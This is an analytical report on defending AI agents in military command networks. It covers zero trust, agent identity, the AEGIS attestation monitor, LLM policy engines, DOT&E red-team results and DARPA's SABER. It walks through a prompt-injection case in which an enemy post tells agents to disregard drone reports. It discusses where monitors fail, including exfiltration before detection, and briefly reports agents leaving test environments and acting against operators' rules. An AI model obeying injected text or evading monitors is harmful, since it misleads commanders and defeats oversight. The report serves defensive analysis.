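Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone without access gets it to use its own access on their behalf. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent handles a company's purchasing and has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent carries out every action under its own name.

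In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had left their test environments. An agent may therefore use valid access for something nobody approved, as a disloyal insider would, even if no enemy has manipulated it.

### From a false report to a wrong option

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and the enemy wants it to take the southern road, where artillery is waiting. An AI agent at the brigade's headquarters keeps the crossing options up to date, using drone reports and public posts from the area. One morning, two drones film the northern bridge intact. The enemy then publishes a post claiming that the bridge has collapsed, and adds a sentence telling any software that reads it to disregard earlier reports about the bridge.

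| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The post enters the secret network in a batch of public reports | The gateway looks for forbidden file types, hidden code and secret labels | Passes, because it is plain text |
| The agent requests the new reports | The policy engine checks its credentials, its server and its right to read the feed | Passes |
| The model reads the post and follows the added sentence | None | The drone reports drop out |
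| The agent requests maps and fuel figures for the southern road | The policy engine checks its right to read them | Passes, because route planning is its job |
| The agent puts the southern road at the top of the commander's screen | The enforcement point checks its right to post options | Passes |
| An officer reviews the option | Human judgement | Depends on whether the officer opens the sources |

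Armies have always had to deal with false reports, and the post might have fooled a human analyst too. But the analyst would have ignored the added sentence or taken it as a sign of deception, and would still have had the drone reports. A single post can also mislead every agent that reads the feed, perhaps in several headquarters at once. The enemy needs no access to the network and, unlike someone who poisons a model's training data, can choose the lie on the day of the battle.

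Zero trust would still prevent worse outcomes. If the sentence had been an instruction to copy the brigade's plan to an outside server or delete entries from a target list, a policy engine that applied least privilege would have blocked the action. The attack on the river crossing succeeds because each step is part of the agent's normal work.

### An identity for each agent

Many agents today run under the account of the person who started them. If an officer's agent opens 4,000 files overnight, the records show the officer opening them, and nobody can tell which ones the officer read. Giving each agent its own identity separates its activity from the officer's. The identity can include which model the agent uses, who is responsible for it and what its task is. Defenders who suspect the agent can also cancel its access without locking the officer out.

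An agent proves its identity with a secret key or token, which a thief could use to impersonate it. ASD's ACSC warns that theft is easier when organisations never change these keys or share one among several agents. An impostor can be hard to spot, because monitoring tools compare it with the normal behaviour of the agent it is imitating. Some agents create further agents to do parts of a job, and these need their own identities too, or the record of actions will stop at the agent that created them.

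Standards for identifying and authorizing AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to develop them. NIST (2026) was still asking the public basic questions, such as how to identify and audit agents and how to limit the damage from prompt injection. The project excludes systems that only look up documents and answer questions, according to ExecutiveGov, but hostile text can mislead those too. NIST published design principles for agents' identity systems only in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

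The Pentagon's planned common identity system, due by September 2027, already has to cover programs as well as people. Agents could greatly increase the number of identities it handles. If units build their own agents without registering them, the Pentagon will not know how many it has.

### Permissions that end with the task

The policy engine uses identities to determine which agent is requesting access. Narrow permissions limit what an enemy can do by steering an agent. The river-crossing agent might be allowed to read reports on one stretch of river and write draft options for one brigade until 18:00. It would have no access to target lists, and any agents it created would have no permissions beyond its own.

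ASD's ACSC gives an example of the risk of checking an agent's permissions only when it starts. A customer-service agent keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker takes over one of its components, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permission again for every action. The stored permission on a captured tablet creates the same weakness, but a headquarters with a working link to its policy engine has no good reason to accept it.

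The policy engine's decisions should also depend on who gave the agent its task. If a private asks a division-level agent to summarise the general's plans, the agent should get only the files that both it and the private may open. Otherwise the private could use the agent to get round the policy.

Agent Network makes it harder to set when permissions expire, because the task of an agent that scans continuously never ends. The Pentagon could divide the scanning into short jobs, such as one for each batch of reports, and start each with a new permission and an empty memory. An injected instruction would then be less likely to carry over from one batch to the next. But the agent would also be less able to notice patterns that build up over weeks, which is one reason to use an agent. One compromise is to keep its notes in a separate store that people can inspect, though an enemy could try to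 plant instructions there too.

### Separating reading from acting

Narrow permissions would not have saved the brigade, because the same agent read the enemy's post and recommended a route. An alternative is to divide the work between two agents. One reads untrusted text but can only fill in a form, with fields such as place, time, condition and source. The other plans the crossing from the completed forms and never sees the original text.

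A gateway can enforce this division because it can easily check that the "condition" field contains one of four permitted words, even though it is poor at judging prose. The form would have no field for the sentence telling software to disregard earlier reports. The reading agent could also run on the unclassified network and send its forms into the secret one through a data diode.

The planning agent would still receive the false claim, as a bridge marked "collapsed" by an unverified public post. But the agent would also have two drone reports marking the bridge "intact", and ordinary software could flag the disagreement for an officer. The enemy would again have to rely on a plain lie, which intelligence staff know how to check.

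Limiting reports to fixed fields loses detail. A villager's remark that a bridge holds cars but probably not tanks may not fit any of them. A free-comment field would preserve the remark, but it would also give the enemy somewhere to write instructions for the AI agents.

### Attestation on a supercomputer

Attestation usually means a computer proves which software it is running. In November 2026, Li, Niu and colleagues extended the idea to what an agent does in *Attestation is All You Need*. They designed a system called AEGIS for supercomputers, where many researchers' agents share storage and machines. They argue that no defence can block every injection, so it is better to catch an agent when it exceeds the limits of its task.

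Before an agent starts, AEGIS gives it a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end its job and cancel its credentials. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent leaving data in a shared folder where another picks it up.

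Li and colleagues staged four attacks on one server, three times each. They hid instructions in a shared data file, left hostile text in a temporary folder, corrupted one of the agent's tools, and had two agents work together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, typically after half a second. In a simulated comparison, three conventional defences each caught two of the four attacks, and a fourth caught none.

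In the simulations, the attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes within half a second, which was nearly everything they sent. A 200-character order fits into 200 bytes, so a half-second delay in stopping a theft on a command network could reveal the time and place of a military strike. AEGIS would mainly prevent thefts that last longer.

The evidence is also thin. Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the checks, and in the simulations, removing any one of four special checks let one attack through. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but that would not be surprising even if its true false-alarm rate were one in 20. Li and colleagues tested larger numbers of agents only in simulation. The design also relies on an uncompromised operating system and job scheduler, so an intruder who controlled those could defeat it.

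Li and colleagues consider the profile the main limitation, because AEGIS can detect only the violations that the profile forbids. The river-crossing agent reads reports, looks up a road and posts an option, all of which its profile would allow. AEGIS would detect the agent opening the target database or contacting an unknown server, but not recommending the wrong road.

### Human approval and the power to stop an agent

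The remaining safeguard is the officer who reviews the option, and the Pentagon's promise about Agent Network also depends on that officer. The officer can catch the error if the screen shows where each claim came from and which reports the agent left out. If it shows only three options, the officer cannot see the evidence of the attack. Software separate from the agent should list the omitted reports, because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction may leave them off the list.

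The other difficulty is finding time to check what agents produce. At the pace of the campaign against Iran, one team working around the clock would have had a little over four minutes for each target. An agent can produce options in seconds, but checking them takes as long as before. A headquarters could reserve this check for decisions it cannot reverse, and let agents reorder a list or draft a message without approval.

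People also need to be able to stop an agent. The Army's Project Griffin, a pilot scheme for agents that defend its networks, requires a master kill switch, an automatic record of actions and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). An undo function can restore a firewall setting, but it cannot reverse a convoy movement that has already taken place.

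In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the American civilian cyber security agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which includes advice on what to do after stopping an agent. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten voluntary practices include securing the monitoring tools, keeping evidence, and checking that containment works before the agent resumes. They are mainly for companies that train and test agents, but may also apply to organisations that use them.

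The three agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take. This excludes prompt injections. The distinction may help researchers, but a duty officer who sees an agent opening the wrong files will not know the cause and should stop the agent in either case.

### AI agents as the policy engine

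Agents send far more requests than people do, and someone has to write the rules for all of them. In *Agentic-ZTA* (October 2026), Roy, Praharaj and colleagues tried letting AI agents make the access decisions as well. They simulated a coalition battlefield network with drones, ground sensors and headquarters belonging to several nations.

In their design, one agent acts as the policy engine and consults up to eight others. Three of these, which handle identity, digital certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none of them does, the other five may assess factors such as the state of the device. Each agent gives the request a trust score between 0 and 1, along with its confidence in that score. The system averages the scores, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, and allows the request if the result reaches a threshold, which was 0.85 for the classified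 network.

Averaging the agents' scores can hide a serious warning from one of them. In one test, four agents gave a drone's request the top score, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose the agent that checks devices had instead given a score of 0.3 because the drone's software looked altered. The confidence-weighted average would be (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.95) ÷ 3.30, or just over 0.85, and the drone would still get access.

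Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 requests they had invented, half of which it should have allowed and half refused. They report 95.0% accuracy, 93.9% precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and 96.3% recall (the share of bad requests that were refused). The system wrongly allowed three of the 80 bad requests (3.75%) and wrongly refused five of the 80 good ones (6.25%).

On a real network, hostile requests are rare. The table applies the same two error rates to 10,000 requests.

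| Hostile requests in 10,000 | Hostile requests allowed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in the test | 188 | 313 | 94% |
| 100 | 4 | 619 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 624 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 625 | 0.15% |

With 100 hostile requests, the system would refuse 715 requests, only 96 of them correctly. Its accuracy would be about 94%, but a system that approved every request would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure of security here. When it refuses a request, the system in this design can also cancel the requester's certificate and isolate the session. Hundreds of soldiers and sensors could therefore lose access without any attack, a much larger version of the self-inflicted denial of service that Resnick warned about.

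These projections are rough because they depend on only three errors of one kind and five of the other. The rate for good requests may be optimistic, since all 80 came from devices with valid certificates, current updates and no faults. A unit in battle would have many legitimate users whose devices did not meet all these conditions.

Roy and colleagues also ran the same requests through if-then rules, which made no mistakes. The rules took 0.7 milliseconds for one request that took the agents about 46 seconds. A request that needed both groups of agents took 134 seconds. At the best speed they measured, the agents would take more than 11 days to handle 10,000 requests. They ran the model without graphics chips. Using these chips would probably make it much faster, but they have not tested this.

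They argue that agents have other advantages, such as explaining decisions in plain language and responding to new threats before anyone has written a rule for them. The test could not show the second advantage because every bad request broke an existing rule.

Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection either, and their design looks exposed to it. The agents read details of each request, some of which the requester supplies, and they all run on the same model, so text that misleads one may mislead the rest. Roy and colleagues say that a single compromised agent can block access but cannot grant it alone. Their test with a copied certificate casts doubt on this. The certificate agent approved the request because the certificate was validly signed, and only the identity agent detected that another drone was already using it. If hostile text had misled the identity agent, the request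 would have gone on to the averaging stage.

Agents might be more useful for drafting rules than for applying them. People could test each draft against past requests, and an ordinary policy engine could then enforce it in under a millisecond, without treating an enemy's text as instructions.

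## The Pentagon's red teams and what repeated attacks on its networks found

The broadest public evidence on how well American command networks withstand attack comes from the Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered and which began in fiscal 2003. Its red teams attack live networks while headquarters are using them. The Pentagon's independent test office, known as DOT&E after its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, runs the programme and reports each year on whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions.

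### How the programme works

Most of the attacks happen during major exercises at combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, such as Central Command. The staff practise fighting a war while a red team, playing the enemy's hackers, attacks their networks. Most of the red teams belong to the armed services. DOT&E pays for their work and for separate assessors who record what happened. In fiscal 2020 DOT&E put the usual cost of an assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, compared with $8 million to $18 million for a large exercise.

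A red team's successful intrusion is supposed to affect the exercise. If the team copies a convoy's schedule, for example, the officers playing the enemy can ambush the convoy, and the headquarters has to cope with the loss. Commanders limit such effects because they could spoil the rest of the training. In fiscal 2025 they still allowed only controlled, low-impact effects, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

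An exercise lasts only a week or two, which gives a red team little time to be stealthy, so DOT&E keeps some teams on the networks between exercises. These standing red teams search quietly for weaknesses, gain access and hand it to the team that will attack during the exercise, but they report critical weaknesses at once. One mission in 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams in several parts of the world. In 2021, planners and operators were so scarce that DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter called the standing operations more "part-time" than persistent.

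Afterwards the testers explain each attack to the network's owners, help them repair the weakness and return to check the repair. In 2018 one major command took no more than 60 days to fix everything the testers had found, and the testers confirmed the repairs. Some of these tests are purple-team assessments like those of Flank Speed.

The table gives the number of assessments in each fiscal year. The 2017 figure is not comparable with the others because DOT&E listed only 12 campaigns for that year, each made up of several events.

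| Fiscal year | Assessments | Standing red-team missions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | Not given |
| 2019 | 44 | 6 |
| 2020 | 33 | 6 |
| 2021 | 45 | 6 |
| 2022 | 49 | 6 |
| 2023 | 50 | Not counted in the total |
| 2024 | 78 | 8 |
| 2025 | 72 | 6 |

The pandemic largely caused the fall in 2020. The totals are a rough measure of activity, since a tabletop discussion and a mission of several months each count as one. They also include tests of America's ability to attack, which reveal little about its defences. These tests made up at least 15 of the assessments in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

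### Moving from one network to another

In 2017 the red teams often moved undetected once they were inside a network and exploited its trust relationships, in which one network accepts another's users or data without checking them again, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year. Commands need these links to support each other, but DOT&E reported that in 2018 a red team's break-in at one command allowed a second red team, playing the same enemy, to attack a different command. In 2025 the standing teams deliberately used access gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions.

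The red teams rarely needed sophisticated tools. They preferred stolen passwords to software flaws because an intruder with a valid login is harder to notice. They also liked to use programs the administrators already had on the network, and defenders caught them much more often when they had to bring in other tools. In 2019 they used stolen credentials to cross networks, raise their privileges and take important information "at will", according to DOT&E.

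Size mattered too. The networks that withstood the red teams in 2017 were small, typically with at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. On the Air Force's main network, with about 800,000 users, red teams found it easy to stay hidden. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, is much more like the Air Force's network than the small ones, although its defenders may have better tools than the Air Force had in 2017.

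These findings support the case for zero trust. They are also relevant to cross-domain solutions, which DOT&E advised the Pentagon in 2017 to use less and monitor better. By 2023, DOT&E had added these solutions to the list of systems whose testing it oversees.

### Zero trust under attack

In 2022, DOT&E wrote in its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter that even partial zero trust could help commands keep operating through an attack, provided that well-trained defenders supported it. At at least two commands that year, the headquarters networks were so well protected that red teams could not break in, or could not move around when given access.

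It is hard to tell how much of this was due to zero trust, because a command that adopts it early probably also has better staff and more money, and DOT&E did not publish a comparison that separates these effects. DOT&E has published examples of technology failing without good staff. In 2017 it found that new security equipment helped little because the armed forces had installed it before training people to use it. A version of the same equipment for SIPRNet did badly in a later assessment, which contributed to DISA's decision to shut it down.

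Zero trust also failed in two limited assessments of classified networks in 2024. In one, poor basic maintenance of the network defeated the protections. In the other, the software's data protection was not working at all during the assessment. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* said the programme had not seen a complete implementation of zero trust anywhere. Flank Speed scored 151 out of 152 in the same fiscal year, so either the programme had not assessed it or DOT&E applied a stricter standard. Two failures are too few to estimate how often zero trust fails on classified networks, but they are a reason to test it there as well as in an office cloud.

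### Attacks by radio and by the front door

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 reports that "relatively simple" attacks carried by radio caused critical disruptions to missions that year. These attacks send malicious data into a system through its antenna, without an internet connection, login or memory stick, so an air gap in the loose sense does not prevent them. A strict air gap would prevent them, but ships, aircraft and field headquarters cannot work without radios.

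DOT&E did not describe the attacks in detail. Its testers have spent years working on transponders, which aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly. Someone who manipulated transponder messages could presumably make a false friendly aircraft appear on a commander's map. Pentagon spokesman Jeff Jurgensen told DefenseScoop that radio attacks are difficult but become more attractive to an enemy as the Pentagon improves its ground networks.

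The testers also break into buildings. In all nine physical missions in 2025, they aimed to show how an intruder on site could reach a network, and they found weaknesses at several facilities that made this possible. Physical access, like the infected drives at Natanz, offers a way into a network that outsiders can't reach remotely.

The programme has begun to assess systems closely related to AI-based command. In 2025 it produced six reports on the Joint Fires Network, Maven's companion system, and the developers used them to fix problems early. The results also helped the network get approval for a cross-domain solution. DOT&E and the Army were planning to assess SIPRNet as front-line units use it, working with I Corps and the 25th Infantry Division, which are both receiving NGC2. DOT&E has not published these systems' weaknesses.

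### The findings that recur

Some warnings appear in the annual chapters again and again. The years in the table are those in which DOT&E made the point clearly.

| Finding | Fiscal years |
|---|---|
| Links between networks let one weakness endanger others | 2017, 2018, 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Passwords and other credentials are poorly protected | 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022 |
| Defenders often fail to stop an intruder who is already inside | 2017, 2019, 2023, 2024 |
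| The Pentagon cannot or does not test its commercial clouds realistically | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 |
| Exercises seldom allow realistic damage | Every year from 2017 to 2025 |
| Red teams lack the people, time or tools to match the most capable enemies | Every year from 2017 to 2025 |

The same vulnerabilities did not necessarily stay open for nine years, since each entry covers a whole class of weakness and DOT&E keeps the details classified. DOT&E reported in 2023 that commands almost always did better when the testers came back. By then, the perimeter defences at most commands had become effective, and red teams in 2024 and 2025 found it harder to get in and stay in.

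The pattern suggests individual commands can repair what testers find on their own networks but have less power over problems they share with others. One headquarters cannot rewrite the contract with a cloud company or redesign the trust between two services' networks. In 2022 DOT&E found that local defenders were relying on protections run by a higher level of the organisation and did not know these had failed. Coalition networks have a similar problem. In 2019 most of those DOT&E observed had no assigned security provider, and most lacked the sensors a provider would need.

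The lack of realism in exercises is the least excusable weakness, because the Pentagon could change it by order. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs directed that major exercises include realistic cyberattacks. Commanders have a reason to resist, because a headquarters that loses its network on the first day may waste the time of thousands of people who came to practise something else. But a staff that has never worked without its network will have to learn how during a war, and DOT&E warned in 2021 that easy exercises give leaders false confidence.

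### Why testers repeat attacks

Repeating attacks is useful because old results become less reliable as networks and attackers change. One failed attack is also weak evidence that a network is safe, because an attack that usually fails may still work occasionally.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who makes ten attempts would therefore probably miss a weakness that an enemy who makes 300 would probably find.

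The same reasoning limits what a test can prove when all n attempts fail. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest value of p that fits this result is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n when p is small. After 300 failures, p could still be as high as 1%. If it were any higher, a run of failures that long would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is 1% | Highest likely p if every attempt fails |
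|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.3% |

The two formulas together imply that a network that has survived 300 attempts by testers may still have a p of 1%, which would give an enemy who also made 300 attempts a 95% chance of getting in. To show with the same confidence that this enemy's chance was no more than 5%, the testers would need about 17,500 attempts without a single success. No human red team could do that in a two-week exercise. In 2024 DOT&E advised assuming that attackers have already got in and giving red teams immediate access, so that they can spend their time testing what an intruder could do next.

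### Where the formulas fail

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but many are nearly identical. If a mail filter blocks a malicious attachment once, it will probably block the same attachment 300 times. Suppose a red team uses ten methods 30 times each, and every repetition of a method gives the same result. The team learns only as much from its 300 attempts as it would from ten. Its chance of finding a weakness with a p of 1% is about 10%, not 95%, and if it found nothing, p could still be as high as 26%. Reporting only the number of attacks can therefore make a test seem stronger than it was. The number of different methods would be more useful.

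The formulas also assume that the network stays the same. If administrators install an update halfway through 300 failed attempts, only the last 150 apply to the new version, and the limit on p rises from 1% to 2%. The update might have introduced a flaw that the earlier attempts could not have found. DOT&E noted in 2019 that attackers can turn most newly discovered flaws into working attacks within 30 days, so a network becomes easier to attack even if nobody changes it.

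Defenders may also notice the first few failed attempts and block the attacker before the 300th, so 1 − (1 − p)^n can overstate the danger from a noisy attacker. The formula is more realistic for an attacker who can wait months between attempts.

The most serious problem is that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, depends on the attacker's skill as well as the network. Three hundred failures by a red team put an upper limit on p for that team only, and more tests by the same team would not change that. If a foreign intelligence service succeeded in 5% of its attempts on the same network, it would need only 59 attempts for a 95% chance of getting in.

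In 2019 DOT&E judged that none of its red teams could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state, and that several had lost so much expertise that it could no longer use them effectively. Private companies pay more, and in 2023 and 2024 DOT&E reported that the teams had lost many of their most experienced people. Testers also often lack the clearance to read intelligence on how the enemy attacks.

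This weakness makes the red teams' failures harder to interpret than their successes. If a tired and underfunded team can break into a command network, a stronger enemy very probably could too, but a failed attack may mean either that the network is strong or that the team is weak. In 2018 DOT&E attributed the red teams' difficulties to both better defences and too little preparation time. The same doubt applies to more recent reports that networks are harder to penetrate, because the teams were losing experts in some of the same years.

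### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and dismiss civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the results. The changes cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Posts fell by about three quarters but programmes by only about a third, so each remaining official has more programmes to oversee. The post figures exclude military staff, and contractors also do some of the analysis.

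GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who could deal with the military leaders of weapon programmes on more equal terms. According to GAO, the reorganisation added a technical director and a section for space and strategic warfare.

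The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO now asks whether Congress should explicitly require such oversight, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for classified programmes. Both questions matter for command software because the armed forces want it quickly and run it largely on secret networks.

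The Pentagon argues that the old arrangement duplicated work and slowed down new weapons. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the office, argued in the 2025 annual report that testers should join a programme early and share data with its developers, because flaws are much cheaper to fix then. But early testing also requires staff, and testers who depend on a developer's data and schedule may find it harder to report bad results. GAO also noted that several factors had helped shorten the list of programmes, so the staff cuts do not fully explain the change.

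The effect on the Cyber Assessment Program is not yet clear. Congress ordered the programme, which should make it harder to dismiss as non-statutory, and the red teams' members mostly work for the armed services. The number of assessments fell only from 78 to 72 in fiscal 2025, but that year had four months left when Hegseth signed his order, and DOT&E may have planned many of them long before.

### Automated attacks

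Software might be able to make 17,500 attempts if people cannot. An automated red team is a program that attacks a network by itself and can run continuously. As early as 2018, DOT&E recommended standing tests by both people and machines on every network that a critical mission depends on, because skilled testers were scarce and the tests would allow constant monitoring.

Progress since then seems to have been gradual. In 2023 DOT&E started a project to find tools that could take over some of the red teams' tasks, possibly with AI. By the end of fiscal 2024 its working group had an early version of a tool that assembles code to imitate an enemy's methods, and another that records what testers do during an attack. DOT&E estimated that the second tool halved the work of keeping those records. That is useful, but the estimate does not measure the red teams' ability to break into networks.

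In 2024 DOT&E was also trying out large language models to find trends across several hundred past assessments, help write attack tools and build realistic practice networks. That October its staff took part in an event that set attacking AI tools against defending ones. The 2025 report lists AI-enhanced tools among the improvements DOT&E wants for red teams. The programme's annual chapters give no success rates for AI attackers and do not compare them with human teams.

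Automation would help most with networks that keep changing. A program could repeat every known attack each night and report the next morning that an update had reopened an old hole, whereas a human team might not return for a year. Automation would help less when the attempts are too alike, because running the same list of attacks a thousand times reveals little new. An AI attacker that invents new methods might offer more variety and skill, but it would be riskier to release on a network that a headquarters is using, because nobody could predict exactly what it would do. Testers could run it on a copy of the network instead, but the copy would lack some of the forgotten accounts and wrong settings that make real networks vulnerable.

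Enemies can automate their attacks too, which lets them make many more attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the first formula gives a human team that makes 300 attempts a 3% chance of success, and an automated attacker that makes 30,000 a 95% chance. The 95% figure assumes that the attempts differ enough from one another and that the defenders do not notice the attack before it succeeds.

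## Attacking the AI itself: SABER and the limits of testing agents

Most of the Pentagon's red teams attack networks, and their methods only partly suit AI models. When a team gets into a server through a software flaw, engineers can usually find and correct the faulty code, then repeat the attack to confirm the repair. A model's weaknesses lie in behaviour it learned in training. That behaviour depends on billions of weights, so there is often no single line of code to correct.

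Suppose testers find that a computer-vision model overlooks a missile launcher under a striped net. Its maker can train it further on photographs of the launcher under that net. The new version will probably recognise the launcher in those photographs, but it may still miss one under a net with wider stripes, and the extra training may have made it worse at recognising trucks. A purple team repeats the original attack after a repair, but that would reveal neither problem.

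Testers of ordinary software can also save effort by grouping similar inputs. If a program accepts ages from 18 to 60, they can try 17, 18, 40, 60 and 61, and assume it treats 41 like 40. This assumption is unsafe for a model, which may answer two nearly identical questions differently. Testing a model therefore takes many more attempts, and results for one version are less reliable evidence of how the next will behave.

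### A red team for battlefield AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, is trying to build a team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions. Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the risks to AI on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented the plan to companies in March 2025. His *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explained that the Pentagon had no adequate tools, procedures or test sites for this work, and no guidelines for certifying the teams that would do it.

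SABER combines four kinds of attack:

- Physical attacks change what the sensors see, for example with a decoy or a printed pattern.
- Adversarial AI attacks exploit weaknesses in what the model has learned.
- Cyberattacks break into computers to reach the model or its data.
- Electronic warfare interferes with sensors and radio links.

An attack counts only if it makes the AI perform worse. Corrupting the images a drone's AI uses to navigate would count, but jamming the drone's radio so that it crashes would not. The team can attack anywhere between the scene in front of the camera and the running model, including the stored training data. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

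The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine for attacks on a drone, and a short period to write up the lessons. Each nine-month stage has four experiments. The attackers try to reduce the vehicle's average speed and to make the drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail. They work with different amounts of information about the model, from full access to almost none. This is useful because an enemy who has captured a drone knows far more about it than one who has only seen it fly.

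### How SABER measures success

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as R = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC). P is the share of its normal performance that the system keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. A lower P, T or C gives a higher R. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the team then aims to exceed it by 10%, 20% and finally 40%.

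Suppose the three weights are equal and P, T and C are all 0.8 in the first experiment, so that R is 1.25. The team could improve R by 40%, to 1.75, by cutting T and C to about 0.46 each while P stayed at 0.8. Its attacks would be quicker and cheaper, but the vehicle would be no slower than before. Assessing the vehicle's vulnerability therefore requires the figures for P as well as the overall score.

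### SABER's contractors and progress

DARPA has hired at least three companies. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin the same month. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May and is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company. The companies supply techniques and tools, and a government team uses them in the exercises.

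SABER appears to have published no results by early December 2026. DARPA had expected the programme to start in November 2025, but HigherGov, a contracts database, lists BAE's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the whole programme follows those dates, the attacks on the ground vehicle began around June 2026 and will continue until about the end of February 2027, followed by attacks on the drone. Outsiders may never see the details, because much of the work is secret and DARPA has to approve any publication.

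SABER will help with only part of an AI-based command system. The models that put yellow boxes around possible targets in Maven are broadly similar to the ones that SABER attacks, so its techniques might help to test them. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes large language models, cyberattacks on command posts and the development of defences, although SABER's attackers will tell a system's owners what they find.

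DARPA intends to pass the methods on to Cyber Command, DOT&E and the Army office that helped attack Flank Speed. DOT&E has since lost most of its civilian posts, so it may have trouble finding people to use the methods.

### The crowdsourced medical pilot

The Pentagon has also asked its own staff to test language models, in a pilot its AI office ran with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on two medical tasks, summarising doctors' notes and answering patients' questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to results the office announced in January 2025.

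The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts the participants tried or how many of the reports described serious faults. The pilot also tested medical uses rather than command, and its participants were not imitating a hostile intelligence service. Its choice of participants is still a useful example, because a clinician can see that a summary has left out an allergy, which a security engineer might miss. Intelligence officers could similarly check summaries for missing launchers, though only those with the right clearance could test a model on secret reports.

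### What repeated attacks on agents found

The best public evidence on how agents withstand repeated attack comes from competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes one in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. For most of the forbidden behaviours, most agents broke the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, so a tester who tried each attack only once might have wrongly concluded that the agents were fairly safe. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate.

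Developers can add defences around a model, such as filters that look for hostile instructions, but many of these have been poorly tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust their approach until something works. The attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The designers had mainly tested against attacks that already existed when they built their defences, and an enemy in a war would not limit itself to those.

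Newer models resist individual attempts better. Gray Swan, a security company, published the results of a prompt-injection competition in 2026. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an enemy with a 0.5% chance each time would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are only a rough guide to the models of late 2026.

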